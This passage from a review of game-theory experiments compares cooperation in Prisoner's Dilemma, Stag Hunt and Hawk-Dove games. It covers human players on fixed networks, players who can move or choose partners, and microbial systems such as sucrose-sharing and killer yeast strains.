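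| Grujić and colleagues, 2012 | 16 | 4 | 3 | from about 70%, declining |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | from about 60% to about 30% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, hubs | 604 | 2 to 16 | 5.67 | from about 60% to about 30% |
| Rand and colleagues, Yale | about 8 | 2 | 6 | high and stable |

The two experiments in the top rows did not meet the condition, and cooperation declined in both. The lattice of 625 pupils met it, but cooperation still declined. Rand and colleagues reply that this lattice provided only one independent observation, and that pupils of 17 or 18 may have experimented more than older players. They note one other exception, an experiment by Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel with four neighbours and a ratio of 5. Its participants had to work out the payoffs from the results, which probably encouraged them to experiment.

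A cluster of cooperators does not survive if its members defect at random. On Rand and colleagues' rings, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 14.1 per cent of the time when the ratio was too low, but only 5.1 per cent of the time when it was high enough. In theory, random switching at 5.1 per cent raises the required ratio to 3.35 with two neighbours and 4.99 with four. The three stable conditions also meet these stricter thresholds. The pupils' ratio of 5.67 with four neighbours is not far above 4.99, so their cooperation could have broken down if they had switched at random slightly more often.

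Other results are consistent with a general decline in cooperation. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (2013) found that both cooperative and selfish choices spread between neighbours when a network is relatively fixed. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), about 70 per cent of players cooperated at the start, but on fixed networks only 43 per cent did in the fifteenth and last round.

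### The Stag Hunt on rings and small lattices

Theory predicts that Stag Hunt players on a ring soon settle on the risk-dominant choice if they play best replies with rare mistakes. Claudia Keser, Karl-Martin Ehrhart and Siegfried Berninghaus tested this in 1998 with a game in which defection was risk-dominant. Seven of the eight groups in which everybody met everybody settled on cooperation within a few rounds. All eight rings ended in defection, though some took a long time.

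The same team extended the comparison in a 2002 study. The working paper behind it, *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures* (Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser, 2000), describes a game with R = 90, P = 80, T = 60 and S = 10. Scaling the payoffs so that R = 1 and P = 0 gives T = −2 and S = −7, far outside the usual unit square. In the mixed equilibrium, players cooperate with probability 0.7.

The experiments placed players in groups of three, in rings of eight with two neighbours each, or in rings or 4 × 4 lattices of 16 with four neighbours each. Each design had eight independent groups, and every group played 20 rounds. In most designs, a player earned the average payoff across all neighbours. In two others, a player earned the lowest payoff from any neighbour, which makes cooperation even riskier.

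Rings produced less cooperation than groups of three, and lattices produced less than rings with the same number of neighbours. On rings, having four neighbours rather than two made no difference to cooperation in the long run. Players on the ring of 16 and on the lattice received the same instructions and payoff table, so the difference between these two designs must come from who was linked to whom.

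Groups and rings may differ partly because a ring has more players. With two neighbours and a mixed share of 0.7, cooperation is the better reply only if both neighbours cooperate, whether in a group of three or on a ring. If each person has an 85 per cent chance of starting with cooperation, the chance that everyone does so is 61 per cent in a group of three but only 27 per cent on a ring of eight. A ring is therefore more likely to start with a defector, whose neighbours then have reason to defect too.

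Under best reply, the ring of 16 has only two resting states, full cooperation and full defection. The 4 × 4 lattice also has resting states with 8 or 12 cooperators. For example, two adjacent rows of cooperators can persist indefinitely beside two rows of defectors, because the straight fronts between them do not move, as on larger lattices.

My, Willinger and Ziegelmeyer (1999) also compared rings of eight with groups without a network, in which everybody met everybody, using three different sets of payoffs. Antonioni and colleagues summarise the results. Most players cooperated in the first round. Groups without a network usually ended on the side of the tipping point where they had started. Rings ended in defection more often, especially when the payoffs made the tipping point higher, but many still reached full cooperation, contrary to the prediction for best reply with mistakes. On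 average, players in groups without a network behaved as best reply predicts, whereas a form of imitation fitted behaviour on the rings better.

### Near-full cooperation against risk dominance

Antonioni and colleagues ran their own Stag Hunt with 80 students in Lausanne, in four sessions of 20. Two cooperators earned 5 each, two defectors earned 3 each, and when the choices differed the cooperator earned 1 and the defector 4. Scaled so that mutual cooperation earns 1 and mutual defection 0, these payoffs give T = 0.5 and S = −1. At the mixed equilibrium two thirds of players cooperate, and T − S is 1.5, which is above 1, so defection is risk-dominant.

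Everyone had five neighbours. One network consisted of four groups of five, with each person linked to the other four members and to one outsider, and had a clustering of 0.6. The other was a random network with a clustering of 0.15. The researchers chose the payoffs so that simulated best-reply players would behave as differently as possible on the two. In each session, participants played two versions of both networks, for 30 rounds each. They saw how many of their neighbours had made each choice, and their own earnings, but not their neighbours' earnings, so they could not copy the best-paid neighbour.

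About 85 per cent of players cooperated at the start, and cooperation quickly rose to nearly 100 per cent on both networks, although it was payoff-dominant but not risk-dominant. The share of cooperators did not differ significantly between the networks. Simulations in which players chose best replies, starting from the same share of cooperators, had predicted a gap of about 31 per cent.

Two of the eight runs on the grouped network ended with at least one group cooperating and at least one defecting. In the final round, 24 of the 32 groups consisted entirely of cooperators, 4 had one defector, and 4 had three or fewer cooperators. Random errors by a few players may have kept other groups from getting stuck in defection, and because so many players cooperated at the start, defectors rarely formed a majority in any group.

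The students did not follow best reply. With a mixed share of two thirds, a best-reply player with five neighbours defects when three of them cooperate and cooperates when four do, so the probability of cooperating jumps from 0 to 100 per cent. Among the students, each additional cooperating neighbour below that threshold raised the probability by roughly 12 percentage points on the random network and 16 on the grouped one, and crossing the threshold added only another 7 to 9 points.

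A student's own choice in the previous round mattered more. Antonioni and colleagues estimated that a student who had just cooperated and saw three cooperators among five neighbours would cooperate again about 85 per cent of the time, although defecting was the better reply. A student who had just defected and saw the same neighbours would cooperate about a third of the time. This persistence protects cooperation when it starts high. If a random 85 per cent of players cooperate, about 84 per cent of players have the four or more cooperating neighbours that make cooperation the best reply. If everyone then played the best reply, the level of cooperation would hardly change in the next round, and chance could push it up or down. Real players mostly kept cooperating, while the few defectors switched to cooperation. When simulated players followed the rule estimated from the students, the difference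 between the networks disappeared there too.

Cassar (2007), in *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, had used a game with the same scaled payoffs on networks of 18 people with about four neighbours each, for around 80 rounds. The networks were rings, random networks or "small worlds", which are highly clustered with a few shortcuts. Most runs started with many cooperators and ended with everyone cooperating. Cassar reports significantly more cooperation on the small-world networks than on the other two types. Antonioni and colleagues consider the differences small and doubt that they are significant, since there were only ten runs.

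Cassar also ran a Prisoner's Dilemma on the three kinds of network, and cooperation was hard to achieve. Rand and colleagues calculated that the game's benefit-to-cost ratio was 4, equal to the number of neighbours, so it just missed the condition that the ratio exceed that number. Results differed more clearly between the two games on similar networks than between networks.

The Lausanne students and the players on Berninghaus and colleagues' rings faced almost the same tipping point (0.67 and 0.7) but reached opposite outcomes. The payoffs may explain why. In Lausanne, moving from full defection to full cooperation raised everyone's earnings from 3 to 5, and a lone cooperator risked losing 2. In Berninghaus and colleagues' game, the same move raised earnings only from 80 to 90, and a lone cooperator risked losing 70. On the payoff plane, S is −1 in the Lausanne game and −7 in the other.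 People appear to respond to how much they could gain or lose by cooperating, and not only to which choice is the better reply.

### Hawk-Dove with fixed neighbours

Few experiments have put Hawk-Dove on a fixed network, so the strongest evidence on the game comes from the Barcelona experiment, which paired people at random and where cooperation averaged 40 per cent. The game with payoffs of 7, 10, 0 and 0 is only on the border of Hawk-Dove, and cooperation in it declined.

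In an experiment with payoffs inside the Hawk-Dove square, the habit of playing the best reply would conflict with the habit of conditional cooperation, because the best reply is to differ from most neighbours and conditional cooperation means matching them. In the Stag Hunt, both habits lead players to match most neighbours.

### First choices, group size and number of rounds

High cooperation in the first round limits what the Stag Hunt experiments can show about networks. The starting share of cooperators was 85 per cent, above the tipping point of two thirds, so a well-mixed population would also have reached full cooperation. In simulations, a lattice has its most striking effect when cooperators start below the tipping point and clusters carry them past it. To test that with people, an experimenter would have to lower the starting share, for example by adding automated players that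 defect in the opening rounds. Rand and colleagues propose using automated players to help clusters of cooperators form.

The experiments do support a simpler part of the argument for the Stag Hunt. Cooperation started high in both games, at roughly 50 to 70 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma on networks and 85 per cent in the Lausanne Stag Hunt. Within about 30 rounds the levels had moved far apart, in the directions the payoffs favour. In scaled payoffs, defecting against a cooperating neighbour lowered a player's payoff by 0.5 in the Lausanne Stag Hunt and raised it by 0.43 in the Aragón Prisoner's Dilemma.

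Spatial effects are hard to observe in small groups. On a 4 × 4 lattice with joined edges, no player is more than four steps from any other, so there is no room for a cluster with an interior and a moving front. Group size can also affect coordination in other ways. In 1990, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil found that small groups coordinated on the best equilibrium of a related game and large groups on the worst. The success of 20 students therefore does not guarantee that 2,000 would succeed.

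Most of the Stag Hunt runs lasted 20 to 30 rounds, whereas simulated lattices can need more than 1,000 steps to settle. Length seems to matter for people too, since Berninghaus and Ehrhart found in 1998 that groups were more likely to coordinate on the payoff-dominant equilibrium when they had more rounds to play. Some of the rings that ended in defection after a short game might have done better in a longer one, although there is no evidence from the ring experiments that they were recovering.

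Everyone in a network influences everyone else, so these experiments have far fewer independent groups than participants. The 1,229 pupils in Aragón formed only two networks, and the 80 students in Lausanne took part in only four sessions. Experiments of this size can rule out the large gap between networks that best reply predicts, but they could miss a modest effect of clustering.

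## Laboratory experiments in which people can move or change partners

On a fixed network, a cooperator with a defecting neighbour can only keep cooperating or defect too. People who can move away or drop a partner can avoid the defector and go on cooperating with the others. In experiments, volunteers who could move around a grid cooperated no more in the Prisoner's Dilemma than volunteers in fixed positions, but those who could accept or drop each partner separately cooperated far more, in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt.

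### A Prisoner's Dilemma with empty cells

Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, had 80 students in Lausanne play in groups of 20 on an 8 × 8 grid with joined edges. Each group filled 31 per cent of the cells and played two runs from random starting positions.

In each round, players saw who stood in the eight cells around them and what those people had last chosen, but not their earnings. They decided whether to change their own choice and whether to step into an empty neighbouring cell. If several people wanted the same cell, the computer picked one of them at random. After the moves, everyone played with their neighbours.

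Two cooperators earned 6 points each, and two defectors earned 2 each. A defector matched with a cooperator earned 8, and the cooperator earned nothing. Scaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, the other two payoffs are T = (8 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 1.5 and S = (0 − 2)/(6 − 2) = −0.5. Buesser and colleagues' simulated players reached full cooperation in this same Prisoner's Dilemma by looking for better sites and copying each other almost at random.

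People did not reach full cooperation. About 40 per cent cooperated at the start, and the share settled around 20 per cent after a few rounds. The experiment had no comparison group that stayed in place, but earlier experiments on full lattices had ended at similar levels.

Groups of cooperators formed when a few people near each other happened to cooperate in the same round, but these groups lasted only a few rounds. Cooperators at the edge had defectors beside them and either walked away or began to defect.

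### What people did differently from simulated movers

In the simulation, defectors at the edge of a group often became cooperators by copying a neighbour, but few of the students behaved like this. Many cooperated rarely or never. Those who cooperated between 10 and 50 per cent of the time were moody conditional cooperators, like the people in the fixed-lattice experiments, and mostly kept defecting once they had defected. Groups therefore lost members at the edge and seldom gained any.

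The students also knew less than the simulated players about what they would earn after a move. A student who stepped sideways lost any neighbours in the three cells on the far side and gained any in three cells that had been out of sight. Cooperators who moved away from a defector could therefore also lose cooperating neighbours. Antonioni and colleagues consider this the main reason why moving did not help. By the end, only 10 to 20 per cent of players moved in any round.

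The students' payoffs were also different, at four times the simulated ones plus 2 points, although both games scale to the same point on the plane. The extra 2 points would not matter on a full lattice, where everyone has the same number of neighbours. When people can move, the extra points make every neighbour more valuable, even a defector.

In the simulation, a cooperator with one cooperating and three defecting neighbours scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it would do better alone. In the laboratory it earns 6 points and loses nothing by staying. Defectors earn nothing from each other in the simulation but 2 points in the laboratory. Nobody has simulated the students' exact payoffs with their way of moving, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the simulated and laboratory results the payoffs explain.

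Cooperators moved somewhat more often than defectors, particularly when they had more than four defecting neighbours. Antonioni and colleagues attribute the moves late in the game to spite, since defecting neighbours did not reduce cooperators' earnings. But cooperators may also have moved in the hope of finding more cooperators, which would raise their earnings.

### Two conventions that pay the same

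A year earlier, the same three researchers had used the same grid for a game with no temptation to exploit others. In *Global Information and Mobility Support Coordination Among Humans* (2014), Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini gave 140 students one of two "conventions", a or b, with ten of each in every group of 20. Two neighbours earned 2 points each if their conventions matched and lost 1 point each if they differed. Players started with 100 points and lost 10 points each time they changed convention, but could move without losing points. Each group played three runs of 30 rounds.

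In all nine runs where players saw only the cells around them, they ended up in two separate groups of roughly equal size, one for each convention.

A player with s matching and d mismatched neighbours earns 2s − d points a round. Switching conventions would change this to 2d − s, a gain of 3(d − s). With one matching and two mismatched neighbours, the gain is 3 points a round, so the player recovers the 10-point switching fee after four rounds, but only if the neighbours stay. Moving away is free and can end the losses at once. About 60 per cent of players moved in the first round, and few ever switched. Those who did mostly switched early, usually when several neighbours had the other convention.

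Once the groups have separated, nobody gains by acting alone. A player with four matching neighbours earns 8 points a round, and would lose 4 a round after switching. Everyone would gain if the groups united, because people in a larger group have more neighbours. Players average 4.2 neighbours in a 2 × 5 block and 5.5 in a 4 × 5 block, which is worth 2.6 more points a round. But ten people would have to switch and walk across together.

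This game is not a Stag Hunt. Both conventions give a payoff of 2, so R = P and neither equilibrium is payoff-dominant or risk-dominant. The game also cannot be placed on the payoff plane, because scaling would mean dividing by R − P, which is zero. The experiment shows whether people can agree, but not whether they can agree on the better of two outcomes.

Cooperators and defectors also have less reason to stay apart in most Stag Hunts than in the coordination game, where both players lose from a mismatch and so both want to leave. In a Stag Hunt with T between 0 and 1, a defector earns more beside a cooperator than beside another defector, so defectors would follow cooperators and cooperators would try to get away, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But a defector among enough cooperators would earn more by cooperating too.

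### A running count of the whole population

In another twelve runs, players also saw how many people followed each convention, but not where those people were. Seven of these runs ended with everyone, or almost everyone, in one group with one convention. The other five ended with two groups, much like the runs without the count.

With the count, a small majority can grow. Players who know that most people have the other convention can expect to meet more of them, so switching looks more worth the fee, and each switch makes the majority larger. If the numbers stay close to ten against ten, the count gives players no reason to prefer either convention, and they sort themselves by moving as before.

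Antonioni and colleagues built a simulation from the students' behaviour. Without the count, the simulated player never switches unless mismatched neighbours outnumber matching ones, and then switches with probability

p = (mismatched − matching)/5,

up to a maximum of 1. With the count, the probability becomes

(2i − 1) + 2(1 − i)p,

where i is the share of the whole population with the other convention, and negative values count as zero. Take a player with one more mismatched than matching neighbour, so that p is 0.2. If 14 of the 20 players have the other convention, the probability rises to 0.52. If only 6 have it, the player does not switch. At ten against ten, the probability is still 0.2.

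With these rules, large simulated populations without the count stayed split even after 3,000 rounds, and only small ones settled on a single convention. With the count, populations of every size tested tended towards a single convention, given enough time. The rules assume that people in a large population would respond to a count as people in a group of 20 do, which the experiment did not test. The 21 laboratory runs also came from only seven groups of students, so they are weaker evidence than 21 runs with separate groups would be.

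### Choosing partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Outside physical space, people can often drop one contact and keep the rest. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) found in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* that cooperation stayed high when players could change their links often. Players tended to cut links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators. According to the Harvard Gazette (2011), nearly 800 volunteers took part, in groups of 20 to 30.

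In that experiment, the software picked at random which links a player could change, whereas *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating* (Wang, Suri and Watts, 2012) let players choose for themselves. Groups of 24 played 12 rounds online, starting with five partners each. Depending on the condition, players could make up to one, three or five changes after every round, every third round or every sixth round. A player could cut a link alone, but a new link needed the other person's consent. Everyone could see everyone else's choices from the last five rounds.

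When players could change partners at least every third round, between 80 and 100 per cent cooperated for most of the game, while cooperation declined on fixed networks. Even one change every three rounds raised cooperation significantly. In the last rounds, cooperation fell to the level of the fixed networks.

This collapse is what one would expect if people had been cooperating because they expected to have future partners. A player who defected early would then lose cooperation later, as in Skyrms's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Near the end, little future cooperation is left to lose, so defecting again earns more whatever the others do.

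However, players rarely punished defectors by cutting links. Only 10 per cent of changes were cuts, and cooperators accepted about 40 per cent of the links that defectors proposed. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the payoffs, because a cooperator gained 4 points per round by adding a cooperating partner but saved only 1 by dropping a defector. They therefore ran a second version in which a cooperator lost 5 points when meeting a defector, and two defectors who met lost 1 point each.

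| Experiment | Cooperator's points from a cooperator / a defector | Defector's points from a cooperator / a defector | Scaled T | Scaled S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonioni and colleagues, grid | 6 / 0 | 8 / 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, first version | 4 / −1 | 7 / 1 | 2 | −0.67 |
| Wang and colleagues, second version | 4 / −5 | 7 / −1 | 1.6 | −0.8 |

In the second version, 22 per cent of changes were cuts. In seven of the nine games with changing partners, cooperation was above 90 per cent in nine of the 12 rounds. Someone without a partner earns nothing, so it matters whether a partner brings a gain or a loss, which the scaled values of T and S do not show.

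This explanation is incomplete. In some games of the first version, almost everyone was linked to everyone by round 4, so there were hardly any links left to add. Cutting a link to a defector would have saved a point, but cooperators started to defect instead. The second version also lowered the scaled temptation from 2 to 1.6, which may have helped cooperation by itself.

Antonioni and colleagues conclude that groups of cooperators help only if people have complete control over whom they meet. But the experiments with links and the experiment on the grid also differed in what people knew. The players in Wang and colleagues' games knew how all 23 others had behaved, while the students on the grid saw only their current neighbours, without names or labels. Knowledge about others matters too. *Know Thy Neighbor* (2014) reports that cooperation in changing networks can suffer when information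 is costly. An experimenter could separate the effects of control and knowledge by showing players on the grid what everybody had chosen.

### Choosing partners in the Stag Hunt

Choosing partners can do more than delay a collapse of cooperation in a Stag Hunt. In *Free neighborhood choice boosts socially optimal outcomes in stag-hunt coordination problem* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2021), 108 people played for 30 rounds in groups of six. Two cooperators earned 95 points each, and two defectors earned 75. When the choices differed, the cooperator earned 5 and the defector 90. This gives T = 0.75 and S = −3.5, with a mixed share of 0.93, so cooperating was the better reply only if all five others cooperated.

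In half the groups, everyone had to play with everyone else. In the others, each pair played only if both wanted to, and if either refused, both earned nothing from that pair.

| Outcome for a pair, average of all rounds | Partners imposed | Partners chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 33% | 72% |
| Both defect | 54% | 12% |
| One cooperates, one defects | 13% | 9% |
| They do not play | – | 7% |

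The two kinds of group did not differ significantly in how many pairs cooperated in the first round. A difference appeared later because, in 23 per cent of cases, cooperators excluded people who had just defected. Of the excluded defectors, 51 per cent cooperated in the next round, compared with 16 per cent of the other defectors. Being included again made no difference to what people chose.

A cooperator who excludes a defector loses 5 points, and the defector loses 90. The threat was so strong that people seldom had to carry it out, and in the last ten rounds pairs failed to play only 2.5 per cent of the time. By then almost everyone was playing with everyone else, as in the groups with imposed partners, but here most pairs cooperated. Cooperation also lasted until the end, although players knew which round was the last. In a Stag Hunt, someone who defects on cooperators in the last round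 earns less (here 90 points instead of 95), whereas in Wang and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma a defector earned more (7 instead of 4).

The same three researchers had found even larger effects in a related game with more than two choices. In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (2011), players chose an effort from 1 to 7. They lost points for their own effort, but the lowest effort among their partners determined what everyone gained. Each player earned 130 points if all chose 7 and 70 if all chose 1. Someone who chose 7 when a partner chose 1 earned only 10.

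In groups of 24 with imposed partners, at least 90 per cent of people chose an effort of 1 or 2 from round 13 onwards. When people could choose partners, at least 98.6 per cent chose 7 from round 9 until the last round, when the share fell to about 90 per cent. Again, people who made little effort lost partners, raised their effort and got them back. Best reply with rare mistakes predicts the lowest effort whether partners are imposed or chosen. A later version of the paper, *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), reports that partner choice helps even when exclusion does not materially affect the person excluded.

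*Highly flexible neighborhood promotes efficient coordination* (2020) found that partner choice can also improve coordination by bringing together people who make a high effort. But flexible links had a drawback on star-shaped networks, because they weakened the central player, who helps the others coordinate.

### The missing experiment: a Stag Hunt with movement

There seems to be no published experiment in which people choose where to move in a population that plays a Stag Hunt, and the same may be true of Hawk-Dove. The nearest Stag Hunt experiments use movement for other purposes. In *Dying to cooperate*, 132 people played an online survival game in which their figures walked around automatically in search of food. In *Investigation of autistic traits through strategic decision-making in games with adaptive agents*, one person and a computer agent moved around a 5 × 5 board to catch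 a stag or a hare, with no other partners to choose from.

Results from partner choice may not carry over to movement. Riedl and colleagues point out that someone who moves away from a bad neighbour also leaves the good ones. On the students' grid, a person had about four neighbours in the later rounds. In the sample Stag Hunt, with its tipping point of 0.6, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours out of four does better to keep cooperating. If it moves away from the defector but meets another, it still does better to cooperate after losing one cooperating neighbour, since two of its three neighbours cooperate. If it loses two, only one of its two neighbours cooperates, and it does better to defect.

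## Experiments with microbes

Experiments with microbes can fill part of the gap left by experiments with people. Yeast cells and bacteria spread into new territory and push each other aside as they multiply, and some strains play games with a tipping point. A cell's payoff is its growth rate, and its offspring inherit its type, so the faster-growing type becomes more common without any cell imitating another.

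### How growth rates reveal the game

Researchers mix two strains that glow in different colours, let them grow, and count the cells of each colour. If one strain's growth rate is higher by d per day, its ratio to the other strain grows by a factor of e^d each day. For example, if the cooperators' share falls from 50 to 40 per cent in a day, the ratio of cooperators to defectors falls from 1 to 0.67, so the cooperators' growth rate is lower by 0.41 per day.

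Researchers can identify the game by repeating the experiment with different starting shares of cooperators and measuring at which shares cooperators grow faster than defectors. The mixed share is the share at which both grow equally fast.

To find T and S, researchers also need to know how much faster pure cooperators grow than pure defectors, which corresponds to R − P. Then

S = (cooperators' lead when almost all cells defect) / (R − P)

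1 − T = (cooperators' lead when almost all cells cooperate) / (R − P).

The result may be temporary, because cells change their surroundings as they grow. Hol, Galajda and colleagues (2013), in *Spatial Structure Facilitates Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, followed cooperating and cheating strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. In well-mixed flasks, the game changed markedly over time and ended as a Prisoner's Dilemma. The two strains coexisted more stably in tiny structured habitats.

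### Why the sucrose game is Hawk-Dove

Baker's yeast grows best on simple sugars such as glucose. To live on sucrose, it makes an enzyme, invertase, that splits sucrose into simple sugars outside the cell. In 2009 Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden let normal yeast compete with a strain that cannot make invertase. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* explains that a cell captures only about 1 per cent of the simple sugar it produces, and the rest drifts away to other cells. Since making invertase uses resources, one might expect a Prisoner's Dilemma.

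In most of their well-mixed cultures, however, the two strains settled into stable coexistence. Each grew faster than the other when it was rare, so the game was Hawk-Dove. Gore and his co-authors attributed this to the benefits of sugar not rising in proportion to its amount.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each cooperator produces one unit of sugar, keeps 1 per cent of it and shares the rest equally with all cells, and that making the sugar reduces its growth by 0.02. If growth were proportional to sugar, a cooperator would gain only 0.01 from the sugar it keeps, so it would grow more slowly than a cell that makes none, whatever the share of cooperators.

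If growth rises with the square root of sugar, the first bit of sugar matters most. A lone cooperator among defectors gains √0.01 = 0.1 from the sugar it keeps, five times the cost of cooperating. In a population of cooperators, where sugar is plentiful, the same 1 per cent adds only 0.005. The two strains grow equally fast when about 6 per cent of cells cooperate. The cooperators' growth advantage follows a curve as their share of the population changes, whereas four fixed payoffs would give a straight line.

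Full cooperation may not be the best outcome for yeast. *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* (MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues, 2010) showed by experiment and mathematical analysis that a mixed population can do better than cooperators alone, as in Hawk-Dove games with S + T above 2.

Population size can also create a tipping point. If too few cells make invertase, there may be too little sugar to sustain the population, so the starting mix can determine whether the population reaches coexistence or collapses.

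Spatial structure seems to help cooperators in this Hawk-Dove game. *Games microbes play*, a conference abstract on the sucrose experiments, reports that it always did, contrary to Hauert and Doebeli's simulations. The disagreement is not surprising, because the simulation results depended on the update rule and yeast cells do not imitate their neighbours.

### Cooperators at an expanding edge

Van Dyken, Müller and colleagues (2013), in *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation*, turned the sucrose system into a Prisoner's Dilemma by using a richer medium on which defectors could grow slowly without cooperators. This removed the advantage cooperators had when rare and let defectors colonise empty ground by themselves. They then added a drug that slows growth and made only the defectors resistant to it, so that a higher dose increased the cooperators' growth disadvantage.

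In shaken liquid, cooperators lost ground to defectors at every starting share and at all four doses tested, although a culture of only cooperators grew faster than one of only defectors. To test the effect of space, Van Dyken and colleagues put droplets of mixed yeast on agar, a solid gel, and let the colonies grow for a week. Yeast cannot move on its own, but dividing cells push each other outwards.

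| Setting | What happened to the cooperators' share |
|---|---|
| Shaken liquid with sucrose | fell |
| Growing colony on sucrose | fell at first, then rose |
| Growing colony on glucose, with the drug | fell from a start of 90 per cent |

The colonies on glucose were the control. Cells there did not need invertase, so the drug held cooperators back while they provided no benefit. On sucrose, the cooperators' share grew at a range of drug doses, even when it started at 1 per cent.

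Cooperators gained ground in two steps. First, only a few cells started each new stretch of the colony's edge, so the edge soon split by chance into sectors that each contained a single strain. Then sectors of cooperators grew outwards faster than neighbouring sectors of defectors and spread sideways in front of them. Defectors still multiplied inside the colony.

A standard formula for an expanding population gives the speed of its edge as 2√(Dg), where D measures how quickly cells spread and g is their growth rate. Van Dyken and colleagues assumed that a cell's growth rate is 1 + bx − c if it cooperates and 1 + bx if it defects, where x is the local share of cooperators. In one of their simulations, b was 0.5 and c was 0.1, which gives T = 1.25 and S = −0.25 on the payoff plane. The speeds are then:

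- 2√(1.4D) for an edge of pure cooperators
- 2√D for an edge of pure defectors
- 2√(0.1D) for defectors invading the cooperators' territory from behind.

The cooperators' edge moves 18 per cent faster than the defectors' edge and nearly four times as fast as the defectors behind it. Cooperators therefore keep gaining territory, even though defectors win wherever the two meet.

The race between sectors is essential to the cooperators' success. In simulations of an expansion along a single row of sites, where no sectors lie side by side, cooperators took over the edge no more often than expected by chance. In a strip 25 sites wide, they took over much more often than that.

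Datta, Korolev and colleagues (2013) obtained a similar result in *Range expansion promotes cooperation in an experimental microbial metapopulation*, using yeast in a chain of populations where cells could migrate only between neighbours. Cooperators became more common at the front and could outrun an invading wave of defectors. The accompanying theory, in *The Fate of Cooperation during Range Expansions*, also describes expansions in which the cooperators fail to break away. Defectors then travel with them and spread much faster than they could alone.

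With copying on a full lattice, a cooperator can spread only by replacing a defector. In these experiments, groups at an expanding edge compete for empty ground, and the group that grows faster gets more of it. Groups of cooperators have this advantage as long as R is greater than P, which is true in all three games.

As on a lattice, a few defectors can invade the cooperators' territory behind the expanding edge in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Hawk-Dove, but not in the Stag Hunt. Van Dyken and colleagues note that cooperation has this advantage only while the population is expanding, and suggest that repeated cycles of expansion and contraction may be needed to maintain cooperation.

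### When partners need each other

Sorting into single-strain sectors is harmful if each strain depends on the other. In *Genetic drift opposes mutualism during spatial population expansion*, Müller, Neugeboren and colleagues (2014) grew two yeast strains that each supplied a nutrient the other needed. Adding some of these nutrients to the agar weakened the dependence or made it one-sided. Strongly dependent strains stayed mixed as the colony spread. When the dependence was weak or one-sided, chance separated the strains at the edge, although both would have gained from staying together.

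As in Hawk-Dove, a cell here does best next to one of the other type, so the process that helped cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma worked against this partnership.

A cheater can also enter such a partnership, taking a partner's nutrient without supplying one in return. Momeni, Waite and Shou built this situation with three yeast strains in *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating*. Space favoured the cooperators, although a cluster of cheaters might be expected to have the same access to the partner strain as a cluster of cooperators.

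### A tipping point between killer yeasts

Giometto, Nelson and Murray (2021), in *Antagonism between killer yeast strains as an experimental model*, studied two yeast strains that each release a toxin to which only the other is vulnerable. Each strain does badly when surrounded by the other and well among its own kind, so it is better to match one's neighbours, as in a Stag Hunt. The first strain made more toxin when the researchers added galactose, a sugar, and the second when they added copper.

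In a well-mixed population, the first strain's share f follows

df/dt = f(1 − f)[r₁f − r₂(1 − f)],

where r₁ and r₂ measure the strength of the two toxins. This is the replicator equation with a tipping point at r₂/(r₁ + r₂). If the first strain's toxin is twice as strong as the second's, the first strain takes over from any share above one third.

Giometto and colleagues estimated r₁ and r₂ by letting each killer compete against a harmless strain. These estimates correctly predicted the outcome when the killers met in liquid, including the tipping point, at every dose and starting share tested. At one dose of galactose, the tipping point was close to one half, and some cultures that started there moved towards one strain and some towards the other.

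To add spatial structure, the researchers spread the weaker killer evenly over agar and put droplets of the stronger one on top. Every 48 hours they pressed each plate onto a cloth and then pressed the cloth onto fresh agar, which supplied new nutrients and preserved the pattern. They repeated this 13 times.

All patches of the stronger strain that began with an area below 12 mm², the area of a circle with a radius of about 2 mm, died out. All but one of the larger patches survived and eventually spread. In a control with two harmless strains, patches of every size kept their area.

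This is direct evidence for a critical patch size, which the theory of moving fronts predicts for games with a tipping point. It also means that a mutant with a stronger toxin may fail to establish itself, because it starts as a single cell.

The patches differed somewhat from those in the simple front equation. Most of the surviving ones shrank before they grew, and a band without cells, about 0.4 mm wide, opened up between the strains. Giometto and colleagues could reproduce this band only by modelling the nutrients as well as the toxins. In their model, the critical size was between 8 and 14 mm².

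Evolution also affected the results. The large patch that shrank contained many cells that were weaker killers. In another patch, the resident strain became resistant to the invader's toxin and won back territory.

The game is closely related to the Stag Hunt, but Giometto and colleagues found no difference in growth rate between the strains, so neither uniform population does better than the other (R equals P), as in the Lausanne experiment with two conventions. The stronger killer corresponds to the risk-dominant choice. The experiment shows that a risk-dominant type needs a large enough patch to spread, but not whether a payoff-dominant type would win against a risk-dominant one. Testing that would require a strain that grows better among its own kind but loses in a mixed culture that starts with equal shares of the two strains.

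### Benefits that drift away

On a lattice, a cooperator helps its neighbours and nobody else. The sugar that a yeast cell releases can feed cells much further away. Allen, Gore and Nowak (2013), in *Spatial dilemmas of diffusible public goods*, worked out what this does to cooperation. Let b be the total benefit of the sugar that one cooperator produces and c its cost. Let φ₀ be the fraction the cooperator keeps and φ₁ the average fraction that each neighbour receives. In a large colony where neighbours compete for the place of a dead cell, weak selection favours cooperation if

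b(φ₀ + φ₁) > c.

If a cell divides everything equally among its four neighbours, φ₁ is 1/4 and the benefit has to exceed four times the cost, which is the familiar rule b/c > k. If the cell keeps 1 per cent, each neighbour gets 5 per cent and the rest drifts further away, the benefit has to be almost 17 times the cost.

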